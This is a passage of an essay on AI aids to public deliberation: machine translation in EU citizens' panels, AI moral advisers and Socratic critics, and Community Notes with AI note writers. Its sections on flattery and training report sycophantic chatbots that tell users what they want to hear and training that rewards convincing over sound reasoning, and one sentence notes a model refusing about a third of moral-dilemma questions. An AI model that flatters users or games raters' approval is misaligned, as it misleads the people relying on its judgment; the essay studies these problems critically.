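| Germany | 6,919 | 83 |
| France | 4,186 | 62 |
| Italy | 3,099 | 51 |
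| Hungary | 2,729 | 279 |
| Belgium | 2,626 | 230 |
| Poland | 1,005 | 26 |
| Luxembourg | 177 | 291 |

About 30% of contributions came from people who didn't give a country. Country is also only a rough guide to language. Belgium, for example, has three official languages.

Hungarians contributed more than ten times as much per head as Poles, although the website translated both languages. Publicity and local organising probably mattered more than language. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *High Level Advisory Group Report*, which advisers wrote during the Conference, mentions critics who blamed the Conference's troubles partly on a lack of visibility. According to the online magazine Democracy Technologies, about 53,600 people registered, which is roughly one EU resident in 8,000. Among contributors who stated their gender, men outnumbered women by three to one. JRC's *Harnessing innovation on online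 deliberation*, a 2025 review from the Commission's own research centre, calls multilingualism essential but lists achieving balanced participation across countries and social groups as one of the challenges.

A Conference official told Democracy Technologies that machine translation had let citizens discuss ideas and understand each other immediately. Translation made this possible, but it is less clear how much discussion took place across languages. The website drew little more than one comment per idea, and the total doesn't show how many comments answered someone who had written in another language. Researchers could find out by comparing each comment's language with that of the idea it replied to. Under several topics, some contributors called for a common language, particularly Esperanto, so that translation would not be needed at all.

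### Interpreters and spreadsheets

The panels brought together about 800 people, a third of them aged 16 to 25, for three sessions between September 2021 and January 2022. Interpreters translated what people said, and organisers limited the number of languages in each small group to keep this manageable. Facilitators typed notes and draft recommendations into a spreadsheet, and software translated them for members to read on a screen.

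Jones, Migliavacca and colleagues (2022), in *Study on the Citizens’ Panels*, evaluated the result for the Commission using surveys, interviews and direct observation. They praised the interpreters, and a strong majority of participants said it was easy to use their preferred language. But interpretation slowed the discussion. People tended to make statements and were less likely to respond directly to one another. When several members of a group shared a language, they often forgot to pause for the interpreters.

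The spreadsheets caused more trouble. Participants complained repeatedly about the translations, and those who could read the facilitator's language had an advantage. In one group, "curriculum" was translated as "qualification". In another, a member called the Finnish version of a finished recommendation "horrible", and the facilitator asked everyone to concentrate on the English text before confirming that they agreed. The Finnish speaker may have agreed to a sentence without being able to check what it meant.

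Later EU panels have kept this division of labour. *Randomly selected people find common cause in 24 languages*, a June 2026 essay from DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, describes a panel of 150 people in late 2025. Twelve groups worked on one set of recommendations, each editing an English text that software instantly translated into four other major languages. Interpreters translated aloud for the remaining languages. The Commission spends about €1.5 million on each panel, and an official said that interpretation costs no more than items such as travel and accommodation. Replacing the interpreters with software would therefore save money, but panels would still be expensive.

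One interpreter thought the slowness helped because people cannot interrupt and have to hear each other out. This is in tension with the evaluators' complaint about missing back-and-forth, but both may be right. A slower discussion could help people understand an opponent's position while making it harder to question that position closely.

### How good is the software now?

Machine translation has improved a great deal since those spreadsheets. WMT, an annual conference, runs the best-known comparison of translation systems. For *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025), professional annotators marked errors in translations of deliberately difficult texts. Human translations were in the top group of statistically indistinguishable entries for only six of 15 language pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro led the other systems in 14 pairs.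 *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) also found that machine translations were more accurate than the human reference, although its rankings changed with the evaluation method.

For widely used languages, software now often matches or beats the human translators in these tests. The tests still leave some doubt about how well it would work in deliberation, because panels depend on both speech and specialised terms. Speech was the hardest material in the 2025 comparison, probably because the transcription software made mistakes, and the best systems still had difficulty with specialised terms.

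Translation may work best when people correct a machine's draft. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) scored entries to the 2026 comparison. Corrected machine drafts had an average rank of 1.3, while translations that people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. This is weaker evidence than the 2025 result because software did the scoring. In 2025, one system came first in nearly every language pair with software scoring but did considerably worse with human judges.

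Quality falls sharply for languages with little translated text to learn from. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) introduces a system for 1,600 languages and compares it with the strongest existing alternative. "High" languages in the table below have at least a million sentences paired with translations, and "low" languages have fewer. The human ratings build on a method called XSTS, which runs from 1 to 5:

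| From | To | New system | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 4.03 | 3.45 |
| High | Low | 2.99 | 1.61 |
| Low | High | 3.26 | 2.69 |
| Low | Low | 2.96 | 2.66 |

The new system is a large advance, especially for translation into low-resource languages. But its ratings for translation into these languages are still about a point lower than for translation between two high-resource languages, and slightly lower than for translation out of low-resource languages. If that second difference holds up, speakers of low-resource languages in a translated discussion would be understood better than they understand others. They might seem to be participating fully while missing much of the argument.

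How well software handles a language depends on how much text it can be trained on, as well as on the number of speakers. Estonian has only about a million speakers, but the EU has translated its laws into Estonian for two decades, which provides plenty of training text. Many African and Asian languages with far more speakers have no similar collection of translations.

### Beyond Europe

The Global Assembly shows how organisers cope when translation software isn't good enough. It selects members at random from the whole world, and first met in 2021, around the time of the COP26 climate summit in Glasgow. In its 2026 assembly on food systems, each of the 105 members has a "community host" who handles translation and technology.

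EU panels share a pool of professional interpreters, and other people in the room can often check their work. A community host works with one person and can explain what an unfamiliar idea means locally, which software does badly. But if the host is the only other participant who speaks the member's language, nobody will notice when the host leaves something out or softens a criticism. Software could translate a recording of the member's own words, and organisers could compare this with the host's version to look for large differences, though the software would work worst in the languages where organisers most need this check.

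### A word that changes the argument

Most bad translations are easy to spot. An Estonian interpreter told DemocracyNext about a machine that turned "foot and mouth disease" into "football and infantry". Mistranslated moral and political terms are harder to spot because the result can still make sense. Many of these terms get much of their meaning from related words and from a country's laws and history, rather than from an object that two people could point to, and the boundaries between their meanings differ across languages.

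The EU's 2025 panel discussed "intergenerational fairness". The usual German term for this is *Generationengerechtigkeit*, and *Gerechtigkeit* is also the ordinary German word for justice. Suppose a member of an international panel says in English, "The AI ban is unfair to young people." She means that slower economic growth would hurt young people more than older people. She may still support the ban, because people often accept an unequal burden for a good reason.

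A natural German translation would call the ban *ungerecht*, which can mean either "unfair" or "unjust". A German member could reasonably take her to mean that the ban wrongs young people, and an injustice is much harder to accept for the sake of safety. The two might then argue about whether the ban violates anyone's rights, though she never claimed that it does. German also has the borrowed word *unfair*, but this often suggests foul play, which she didn't mean either.

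The problem becomes obvious if she says that the ban is "unfair but not unjust", because translating both words as *ungerecht* would make her contradict herself. If she says only that the ban is unfair, no contradiction reveals the problem. Annotators looking for errors would probably accept the translation, so a system could score very well at WMT and still cause this misunderstanding. A translation tool could help by marking words that have several defensible translations and asking the speaker what she means. Organisers could also agree on a short glossary before the discussion starts, although deciding what "fairness" means may be a large part of the panel's job.

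Noticing a misunderstanding can even be useful. The EU's research information service, CORDIS, describes a project that studied multilingual social movements in Europe and the United States over ten years of fieldwork. The project concluded that differences and misunderstandings can lead to more inclusive and effective decisions, possibly because people who expect to be misunderstood explain themselves more carefully. The EU panels also had long discussions about what particular words meant. Jones and colleagues regarded these mainly as time lost from deeper deliberation, but some of that time may have been spent on deeper deliberation. If so, very fluent software could do harm by hiding disagreements that would have made people stop and ask.

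### When the answer depends on the language

Panel members may also ask a language model for advice, and its moral answers can differ between languages. *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language We Prompt Them in* (Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues, 2024) tested three models on moral dilemmas in English, Spanish, Russian, Chinese, Hindi and Swahili. GPT-4 was the most consistent, while ChatGPT and Llama 2 showed marked biases in languages other than English. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested 19 models in more than 100 languages on whom a vehicle should spare when it cannot spare everyone. The models' choices matched human preferences considerably better in some languages than in others.

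These models are now old, so the size of the differences today is uncertain, and so is their cause. A model may have learned different values from Hindi and English texts, it may reason less well in Hindi, or the translation may have slightly changed the question, as with *ungerecht*. Models also change their answers when someone rewords a question within one language, so a good test would compare the variation between languages with the variation between paraphrases.

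For a panel, this could create disagreements that nobody holds. If a German speaker and a Hindi speaker consult the same model about the ban and get different moral advice, they may think they have found a cultural difference. But perfect consistency could be harmful too. Enríquez and colleagues cite research that found a bias in language models towards Western cultural values. A model that gave the same Western-leaning advice in every language would push the whole panel in one direction, as a single adviser might push 100 forecasters.

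People's own answers can also depend on language. In *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014), Costa, Foucart and colleagues asked English and Spanish speakers whether they would push a man off a footbridge, killing him, to save five others. The share who said yes was 18% among those who read the question in their native language and 44% among those who read it in a foreign one. The experiment can't show which answer is wiser, but it suggests that holding an international meeting in English could affect its moral conclusions, even if everyone there can follow the discussion.

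### Do translated discussions change minds?

In DemocracyNext's essay, an observer reports that almost every citizen he met at the 2025 panel said it had changed their mind. That is encouraging, but these were informal conversations with people who had enjoyed the experience, and he doesn't say which opinions changed. We also can't tell how much translation contributed, because three weekends of expert briefings and discussion might have changed as many minds in a single language.

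*Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) analysed two online deliberative polls that covered 32 countries and had 6,342 and 1,529 participants. It measured "opinion mixing", which is how much a discussion changes the ranking of participants by their support for a proposal. If everyone becomes ten points more supportive, the average rises but the ranking stays the same. The ranking does change if some supporters and opponents switch sides, even if the average hardly moves. This measure would be useful for studying translated discussions, since an average could hide most of their effect. But comparing opinions before and after a discussion cannot isolate the effect of translation.

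The EU-funded project EuComMeet came closer to testing the technology itself. About 400 people took part in online discussions, first with others from their city, then nationally, and then with people from at least two other countries. The platform included automatic moderation and text translation. The project's leader told CORDIS that the project had shown such a platform could be robust and support open dialogue, but his team was still analysing the data on its effects. Democracy Technologies reports that developing the translation and moderation tools was one of the main challenges.

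A more direct experiment would put people with different native languages into small groups and randomly give each group machine translation, human interpreters or only a shared second language. Researchers could then run the same checks as for the Habermas Machine, such as whether a fact that only one member knows reaches the others. They should include low-resource languages, because good results in French and German would be weak evidence of how well translation would work in a global assembly.

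The effect on decisions is even less certain. At the Conference, ideas posted on the website seem to have had little influence on the panels. Evaluators sat in on 40 small-group sessions and heard the website mentioned in only seven, though it may have influenced members in less obvious ways. Citizens also told the evaluators they didn't understand how the panels' recommendations became the Conference's final proposals. The clearest institutional result is that the Commission has kept using citizens' panels, with the EU's seventh in late 2025. That shows officials value the format, but not that translated discussion has improved their policies.

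## AI as a critic of moral arguments

Translation can help people understand each other's moral arguments, but they still have to judge whether those arguments are good. An AI critic could look for weak points and leave the conclusion to the people who asked.

Suppose the minister's opponents argue that her ban harms people not yet born, because powerful AI could support a far larger population and every year of delay prevents many worthwhile lives. Her supporters reply that how well people live matters more than how many people there are. Both sides are doing population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. One of the field's best-known puzzles illustrates what an AI critic could contribute and where it would have to stop.

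### Three judgments that cannot all hold

The philosopher Derek Parfit set out the mere addition paradox in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It compares three possible worlds. In the invented figures below, any life above 0 is worth living, and totals are in billions:

| World | Who exists | Total welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 billion people at 100 | 100 | 100 |
| A+ | The same people at 100, plus 1 billion others at 40 | 140 | 70 |
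| B | The same 2 billion people as in A+, all at 80 | 160 | 80 |

Many people find each of these judgments plausible:

1. A+ is not worse than A, because it only adds people whose lives are worth living and harms nobody.
2. B is better than A+, because it has more welfare in total, a higher average and no inequality.
3. B is worse than A, because everyone in B lives less well than the people in A, and greater numbers don't make up for that.

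But the three judgments can't all be true. If A is better than B (the third judgment) and B is better than A+ (the second), then A is better than A+, which contradicts the first.

Having found the contradiction, a tool could work out which judgment each theory gives up:

| Theory | A | A+ | B | Gives up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up everyone's welfare | 100 | 140 | 160 | Judgment 3 |
| Take the average | 100 | 70 | 80 | Judgment 1 |
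| Add up how far each life is above or below a "critical level" of 70 | 30 | 0 | 20 | Judgment 1 |

A few philosophers, such as Larry Temkin, keep all three judgments and deny that "better than" must be transitive. Software is useful here partly because the results depend on details that people overlook. With a critical level of 50, the scores become 50, 40 and 60, and the theory conflicts with both the first and third judgments.

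A tool could also search for counterexamples. Suppose we add 10 million people in agony, at −100, to world A. The average falls to about 98. If we instead add a billion people with excellent lives, at 90, it falls to 95. Judged by the average, then, adding the people in agony is less bad. The critical-level theory has a similar problem. With the level at 70, adding a billion people at 60 is worse than adding the 10 million in agony. The total theory avoids this but implies that some enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than A, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion.

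At this point the tool has nothing more to calculate, because every way out has a drawback and deciding which drawback is easiest to accept is a moral judgment. Counting the objections to each theory wouldn't help, since anyone can split one objection into two. Still, the minister and her opponents would know where they disagree, and some of them might discover that they had been relying on all three judgments at once.

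### An adviser or a questioner

Philosophers had proposed two designs for such a tool before modern chatbots existed. *The Artificial Moral Advisor. The “Ideal Observer” Meets Artificial Intelligence* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) describes software that applies the user's own principles. The user enters moral criteria, or answers questions from which the software infers them. The software then collects the relevant facts and ranks the options by how well they fit those criteria. For example, someone who cares about animals might ask which restaurant to choose. The advice always takes the form "if these are your principles, you ought to do this."

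The adviser is meant to resemble philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", who knows every non-moral fact and judges consistently and without bias. Unlike Firth's observer, it takes its values from the user. Malicious users could exploit this, so Giubilini and Savulescu would have a group of moral experts install filters, for example to stop the software from advising anyone to steal.

They also expect surprising advice to make people think. A utilitarian, who wants to do as much good as possible for everyone, might learn that she ought to give away most of her income. She could then give more or change her principle. This process aims at what philosophers call reflective equilibrium. In the narrow version, a person's principles and her judgments about cases fit together within one moral outlook. The wide version also requires her to have weighed that outlook against rival ones.

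Lara and Deckers (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, think this leaves the user too passive. She can accept the advice without understanding how it follows from her values, and if the machine broke, she might reason no better than before. The design also gives her little reason to question values she has already entered. They propose a Socratic assistant instead. The user states a view first, the assistant questions it, and the user makes the final judgment. The assistant would point out false factual premises, vague concepts and logical errors, and say where the view departs from common sense or from the main moral theories.

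It would also monitor the user's body and warn when hunger or lack of sleep might impair her judgment. This monitoring makes it less clearly a bounded tool, but a developer could easily leave the feature out.

Population ethics shows how the two designs differ. If a user gave Giubilini and Savulescu's adviser all three of Parfit's judgments, it could not produce a consistent ranking. It would have to ask her which judgment to drop, as a Socratic assistant would. But the choice of questions can also favour a theory. Repeated questions about lives barely worth living will make the total theory look bad, and repeated questions about people in agony will do the same to the average theory. Lara and Deckers want algorithms that prevent bias towards any theory. A user could check for such bias more easily if the tool also listed the hardest questions for the views it had not challenged.

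Lara and Deckers doubt that a computer could ever make moral judgments itself. They imagine a man who likes mussels and finds some unknown but similar animals on a beach. As he lowers them into boiling water, they say "cook me". He might be moved to stop, but software that relies on features chosen in advance would go on classifying them as mussels. The example is dated, since a current language model would point out that the animals had spoken. The model may or may not understand why that matters, but a critic may not need to if it raises the point with someone who does.

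According to Nautilus, nobody had developed the Socratic assistant commercially, although companies had contacted Lara about it. Anyone can now get a rough version by telling a chatbot to ask questions and withhold its opinion.

### People follow moral advice without noticing

However, most people ask chatbots for answers. For *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked ChatGPT in December 2022, using several wordings, whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five. It produced arguments for the sacrifice in some answers and against it in others.

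They then showed one of six such answers to each of 1,851 people in the United States, who judged one of two cases. In the first, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a track where it will kill one. In the second, as in the experiment on foreign languages, the only way to save the five is to push a man off a bridge. People found the sacrifice more acceptable after reading an argument for it than after reading one against it, and in the bridge case the advice reversed the majority view. Telling readers that the advice came from a chatbot made almost no difference. This is a little surprising, because Myers and Everett found in 2025 that people trust human moral advisers more than AI ones even when the advice is identical, and it suggests that distrust may not protect people from being influenced.

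When Krügel and colleagues asked participants whether they would have made the same judgment without the advice, 80% said yes. But the judgments participants thought they would have made still matched whichever advice they had read.

The analysis covers only the 767 people who could say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was. Krügel and colleagues planned this restriction in advance, but people who remember advice may also be the ones most affected by it. Participants also read a transcript instead of having a conversation. Changing one's mind because of a good argument is fine, but it is worrying that participants shifted, without realising it, toward whichever advice they were randomly assigned. Showing everyone arguments on both sides might have prevented much of this, and Krügel and colleagues suggest that users ask the chatbot for alternative arguments.

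Newer models may be more consistent, but that creates a different problem for a society. Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2025), in *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, put the same two cases to two OpenAI models from 2024, a thousand times each:

| | Older model (GPT-4o) | Reasoning model (o1-mini) |
|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley: "yes" | 41.5% | 99.2% |
| Push the man: "yes" | 0% | 40.1% |

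The reasoning model refused to answer about a third of the requests in the bridge case. Random advice largely cancels out across a population, but a consistent adviser has the same effect as the adviser that the 100 forecasters shared, and an update to the model can suddenly change the direction of its influence. Consistency alone is not evidence that an answer is right. Pfeffer and colleagues used one wording per case and required a yes-or-no answer, so models may behave differently in an ordinary conversation.

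Models can also have biases unrelated to moral theory. Research described by PsyPost found that they favour doing nothing over acting even more strongly than people do. They also tend to favour one of the words "yes" and "no" over the other, which people don't. A user can catch advice that depends on the wording of the question by asking both "Should I act?" and "Should I refrain?"

### High ratings are not right answers

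In several studies, people have rated the moral reasoning of language models highly. Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes the New York Times advice column The Ethicist. According to The Decoder, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. They rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's, and the ratings for nuance did not differ significantly.

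*Can AI Provide Ethical Advice* (2023), an earlier study, compared GPT-4's advice with 20 of Appiah's columns, and raters found the two equally useful on average. The researchers gave GPT-4 a sample of Appiah's writing so that the styles would match, and the raters didn't know who had written what. Knowledge at Wharton reports that the raters were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students and 18 experts (13 academics and five clergy).

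GPT-4o may have given better advice than GPT-4, or its advantage may disappear when the styles are alike. The second explanation has some support. Aharoni and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, found that people rated a model's moral explanations above those of university students, and *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs* attributes that result to the way the model writes. Aharoni and colleagues were cautious too, pointing out that criminal psychopaths can also tell moral rules from mere conventions.

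The larger difficulty is that nobody can check whether people rating advice on moral dilemmas are rewarding wisdom, kindness or well-organised paragraphs. Marcoci and colleagues could work out how often their expert raters favoured the more accurate answer, but only because their problems had known answers.

Enríquez's *Beyond argumentation* (2025) measured what happens when people spell out their own arguments to an AI that withholds its opinion. It reports two preregistered experiments with 5,000 participants. In the first, about access to guns and mental health, some people had this kind of Socratic dialogue, while others wrote down their reflections, had an AI help with their emotions or had one correct their grammar. The dialogue moderated extreme positions more than any of the alternatives did. Two of those alternatives also used AI, so it is unlikely that people were merely responding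 to the technology. The second experiment compared the dialogue with grammar correction on abortion, handgun rules and voter identification.

Enríquez and colleagues add that people felt as much in control of their views as the other groups did. This is encouraging, because Krügel's participants had taken on a chatbot's position without knowing it. But the AI never looked for flaws in anyone's argument, so the experiment tests only a small part of what Lara and Deckers want. Moderate views can also be wrong. In Aristotle's Athens, it would have been extreme to think that slavery should end.

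### Training without an answer key

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written for years about AI and philosophy, is among those who think the lack of checkable answers in philosophy will corrupt the tools themselves. Companies train chatbots partly by having raters compare pairs of answers. A second model learns to predict the raters' preferences, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that this model scores highly. A mathematical proof can be checked, but raters of philosophical arguments can mostly report only what convinced them, so the chatbot may learn to be convincing.

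Rewarding a model for winning over raters can teach it clever wording instead of sound reasoning, even if the raters are usually right. Suppose they prefer the sounder argument three times out of four. If every win earns the same reward, training reinforces whatever won in the fourth case as much as what won in the other three, and clever wording may be easier to learn. The more capable the model, the harder it is for raters to tell which it has learned.

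Developers could instead have a model imitate an expert, but they would then have to choose the expert. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early example, MedEthEx. A medical ethicist scored cases on four duties, such as respecting a patient's autonomy and avoiding harm, and said what was right in each. The software then looked for a rule that fitted all her answers. It couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed, so at best it could predict what one person would say. *Limitations of Computational Morality* (2026) questions two more basic assumptions of such projects, that moral expertise exists and that machines could have it.

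One of several replies to Dai is that much of a critic's work does have right answers, such as whether Parfit's three judgments contradict each other or what the average of 1,010 million numbers is. In 2024 the research group AI Impacts held an essay competition on automating wisdom and philosophy. Gabriel Recchia's entry, *Should we just be building more datasets?*, suggested collecting test material for skills such as spotting errors and misleading statements. The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell, in *Philosophy's Digital Future*, proposed using AI to map the positions and arguments in philosophical debates. Other philosophers could check such a map without first agreeing on who is right.

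We would learn more about AI critics from tests of this kind than from the studies above, which mostly asked models for a verdict or advice. The arguments should be new, because Parfit's paradox is in so many textbooks that a model could repeat the analysis from memory. Philosophers could write 100 short arguments, plant a serious flaw in 20 of them and ask a model to find the flawed ones. They would also have to count false alarms. If a critic caught 18 of the 20 flaws but also objected to 40 of the 80 sound arguments, only 18 of its 58 objections, or 31%, would be correct. Readers would soon learn to ignore it or, worse, would drop good arguments because it objected to them.

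Another reply is to judge a tool by whether it influences people the way a fair discussion would. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens gives its views before and after a structured discussion. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* introduces DeliberationBench, which compares an AI's influence on people's opinions with the influence of such a poll on the same topic. This would expose a chatbot that pushed users toward views that a fair discussion doesn't lead to. However, it can't detect mistakes that the whole society shares, which are the ones MacAskill was most worried about.

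A third reply is that human philosophers have no answer key either, and their careers also depend on convincing people. This is true, but philosophers make different mistakes from one another and criticise each other's. If one company's model criticised most of the world's moral arguments, nobody would be well placed to notice the flaws it always missed. A ministry could reduce this risk by using models from several companies and having philosophers review a sample of the criticism, though models trained on similar text and ratings may still miss the same flaws.

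Together, the replies give fairly strong reasons to use AI to check a moral argument, but only weak reasons to trust the AI's verdict.

### Flattery

Rating an answer highly because it is agreeable encourages sycophancy. Enríquez and colleagues describe experiments by Rathje and others in which sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants thought the chatbot that agreed with them was unbiased and the one that disagreed was biased, although both were equally slanted in opposite directions.

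Sycophancy would be especially damaging in a critic. If the minister asks which of Parfit's judgments to give up, and mentions that she has never liked the first, a sycophantic model will answer that the first is doubtful and cite a respectable theory, since every option has one. Her opponent could ask the same question and get an equally learned defence of the opposite answer. Both would come away more confident, and neither answer would contain an error that anyone could point to.

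Users have a simple defence. The minister can submit an argument as her opponent's work, then submit it again in a fresh conversation as her own, and compare how severe the criticism is. Developers could run the same test on thousands of arguments and publish the difference. The incentive is harder to fix, because people who choose their own chatbot may prefer one that agrees with them, and Ming's participants disliked the model that only asked questions.

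### Losing the habit of reasoning

Someone who always asks a machine for objections may get worse at thinking of them. Lara and Deckers call this moral deskilling, a term they take from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. They also draw on Aristotle to argue that moral understanding, developed through practice, is part of a good life. If so, people who relied on the machine would lose something even if its advice were excellent.

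Enríquez and colleagues warn that people who outsource their opinions may reason less well independently, but there is still little evidence that this happens. They cite Gerlich's 2025 research, which linked AI use with weaker critical thinking. But that was a survey, so it can't show whether AI weakened people's reasoning or whether people who dislike hard thinking use more AI. It also concerned critical thinking in general, not moral reasoning in particular. A better study would have one group discuss moral problems with an AI critic for several months and another group discuss them without one, then take the critic away and compare how many good objections each group finds to a new argument. This would test Lara and Deckers' worry about what happens when the machine stops working.

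Most of the proposed remedies make the user do more of the reasoning. Lara (2021), in *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement*, argues that AI could improve on human teaching only if it aimed to strengthen people's capacity to decide for themselves. Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, want advisers that inspire people to act well instead of telling them what to do. Enríquez and colleagues suggest offering several options instead of one recommendation, and keeping the assistance off until someone asks for it.

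Having users speak first may protect them less than it seems to. In Ming's small forecasting pilot, people who used a model to check their own guess did worst, while those who argued with it did best. A Socratic assistant could produce either pattern, depending on whether it keeps challenging users after their first reply, which a sycophantic assistant would not do.

Deskilling may also matter less for a government than for a person. A minister with two weeks to decide about the ban needs the strongest objections, and it hardly matters whether she could have found them herself. Her officials could run both sides' briefs through the critic, publish the objections and require each side to answer them in writing. Citizens on a panel, however, are there to form their own views, so they could spend the first session finding objections without the software and then use it to see which ones they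 had missed.

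## Fact-checking by cross-party agreement: Community Notes

Much of the argument about an AI ban would take place on social media. Suppose someone claims in a popular post on X, formerly Twitter, that the minister's ban has destroyed a million jobs. Volunteers can propose a short note that gives the real figure and a source. The note appears under the post if people who usually disagree with one another agree that it is helpful.

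Twitter, now X, launched Community Notes in 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. It is probably the most widely used tool for improving public reasoning. In January 2025, Meta announced that it would replace its professional fact-checkers in the United States with its own version, which uses the same open-source algorithm (de la Fuente, Doctor and Hohlfeld, 2025, *The trust-consensus paradox*). TikTok and YouTube have adopted similar systems. *Some tools for collective epistemics* (Cotton-Barratt, Lizka and Sourbut, 2026) advocates such notes everywhere online.

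### How the algorithm finds agreement

Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, describe the original algorithm. A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and a "not helpful" rating as 0. The software predicts each rating like this:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

Here μ is the average tendency to call notes helpful, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and iₙ is how helpful the note seems to raters in general. The last term multiplies a factor for the rater by a factor for the note. It is positive when the note suits the rater's viewpoint and negative when it doesn't.

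The software receives no data on anyone's politics. It calculates the values that best reproduce all the ratings, and *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) explains that the resulting rater factor closely matches left–right politics. The note's score is iₙ, and in the 2022 version, a note appeared if its score was at least 0.40.

Suppose 100 people rate two notes on the post about jobs. Ninety support the ban and have a factor of −1, and ten oppose it and have a factor of +1. The average μ is 0.4, and everyone is equally generous, so iᵤ is 0. One note calls the claim a lie spread by AI companies, while the other gives the official job figures with a link.

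| | Helpful to supporters | Helpful to opponents | Total | Note factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A lie spread by AI companies" | 90 of 90 | 1 of 10 | 91 | −0.45 | 0.15 |
| Official figures | 81 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 89 | −0.05 | 0.45 |

The first note gets more "helpful" votes, but only the second appears, because the software attributes most of the first note's popularity to the raters' viewpoint. This is a form of bridging, like Polis's consensus score, but Community Notes places people along a line instead of sorting them into groups.

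The example leaves out a penalty that the real software puts on large values. The penalty is five times heavier on the general terms, including the note's score, than on the factors, so the software uses viewpoint to explain as much of the ratings as it can before using the general terms. The penalty also holds down the scores of notes with few ratings.

The 2022 version ignored raters whose early ratings matched the provisional verdicts less than 66% of the time. Together with a filter on people who wrote poor notes, this removed about half of all raters. Such a filter keeps out trolls, but it could also silence people who were right when most raters were wrong. X has since moved to five scoring models, one of which requires more cross-party agreement for certain topics, according to *Community Notes* (2025).

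### Notes work, but often too late

The notes that appear seem to be mostly accurate. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Allen and others that found 97% of the COVID-19 and vaccine notes it examined entirely accurate. Accuracy may be lower on subjects with fewer authoritative sources.

Notes also change what people believe. Wojcik and colleagues randomly showed some Twitter users misleading posts with notes and others the same posts without them. People who saw notes the algorithm had selected were about 26% less likely to agree with the misleading claim, and the effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans. In an earlier round, notes chosen by bridging reduced agreement by 41%, compared with 22% for notes chosen by a large majority vote. When Twitter randomly hid notes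 from some users during normal use, those who saw the notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost the post.

The designers ran these tests themselves, but outside researchers have since found large effects too. Miller and colleagues cite one study in which reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and another in which notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average.

The main difficulty is delay. *AI Writers on Community Notes* (2026), a study by the R Street Institute, an American think tank, found that notes that reached a verdict took a median of about six hours. If a false post would get 10,000 reposts, 8,000 of them in the first six hours, a note that then cuts the remaining 2,000 by 46% prevents 920, or about 9% of the total. Engadget's *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts* (2026) quotes a study of 237,180 posts and their reposts, published in Nature Communications,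 which concluded that notes often arrive too late for the most viral stage of a post's spread.

X notifies anyone who liked, reposted or replied to a post that later got a note. In July 2026 Elon Musk said X would start sending them direct messages. Contacting them could correct some of the beliefs that a late note misses, but it can't undo the reposts.

### Most notes never appear

The R Street Institute found that only 8.9% of notes written between September 2025 and March 2026 earned the status that makes a note visible. Most of the rest got too few ratings to be accepted or rejected.

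The Community Notes algorithm also fails to surface many corrections on polarising subjects, which Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026) blame on its design. Their paper, *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, analysed 1.9 million notes and 135 million ratings, using data on political positions in 13 countries.

After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, for example, posts on X claimed that a late update of 24,000 votes had included none for Spencer Pratt, a conservative candidate. One post got 4.6 million views. The claim was false and easy to check. Dozens of people wrote notes correcting it, but none appeared, because raters couldn't agree on the facts (DiResta, 2026, *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*).

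One case can't show how often this happens, and a note about a disputed election may fail for lack of ratings or lack of agreement. Renée DiResta, who studies election rumours, later built her own AI note writer. She reports in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that one of the bot's notes, on a false story about the politician James Talarico, got only five ratings. Users had proposed more than 100 notes on the most prominent posts about that story, and only about 2% had succeeded when she checked.

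### AI starts writing the notes

X opened note writing to AI in 2025, and the first AI writer began work that September. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) had set out the principle that both people and language models may write notes but only people rate them.

A new AI writer has to pass automatic checks on its 50 most recent notes before people see any of its work. For instance, at least 95% of them must contain working links. X then limits how many notes the writer may submit, based on its "hit rate":

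hit rate = (notes rated helpful − notes rated unhelpful) / all notes with a status

Notes that still need more ratings count in the denominator of the hit rate, with some exceptions for posts that few people see. If 15 of a writer's 100 recent notes were rated helpful and 5 unhelpful, its hit rate is 10%, and it may submit 50 notes a day. A hit rate of 20% raises the limit to 500.

X itself runs by far the largest AI writer, which it calls the Community Writer. The software takes posts that users have flagged or questioned and estimates which could get a successful note. Versions of Grok, the chatbot model that X uses, research the posts and draft notes, and other models discard the weak drafts. After submitting a note, the software checks the note's ratings every minute and deletes it if it looks likely to fail.

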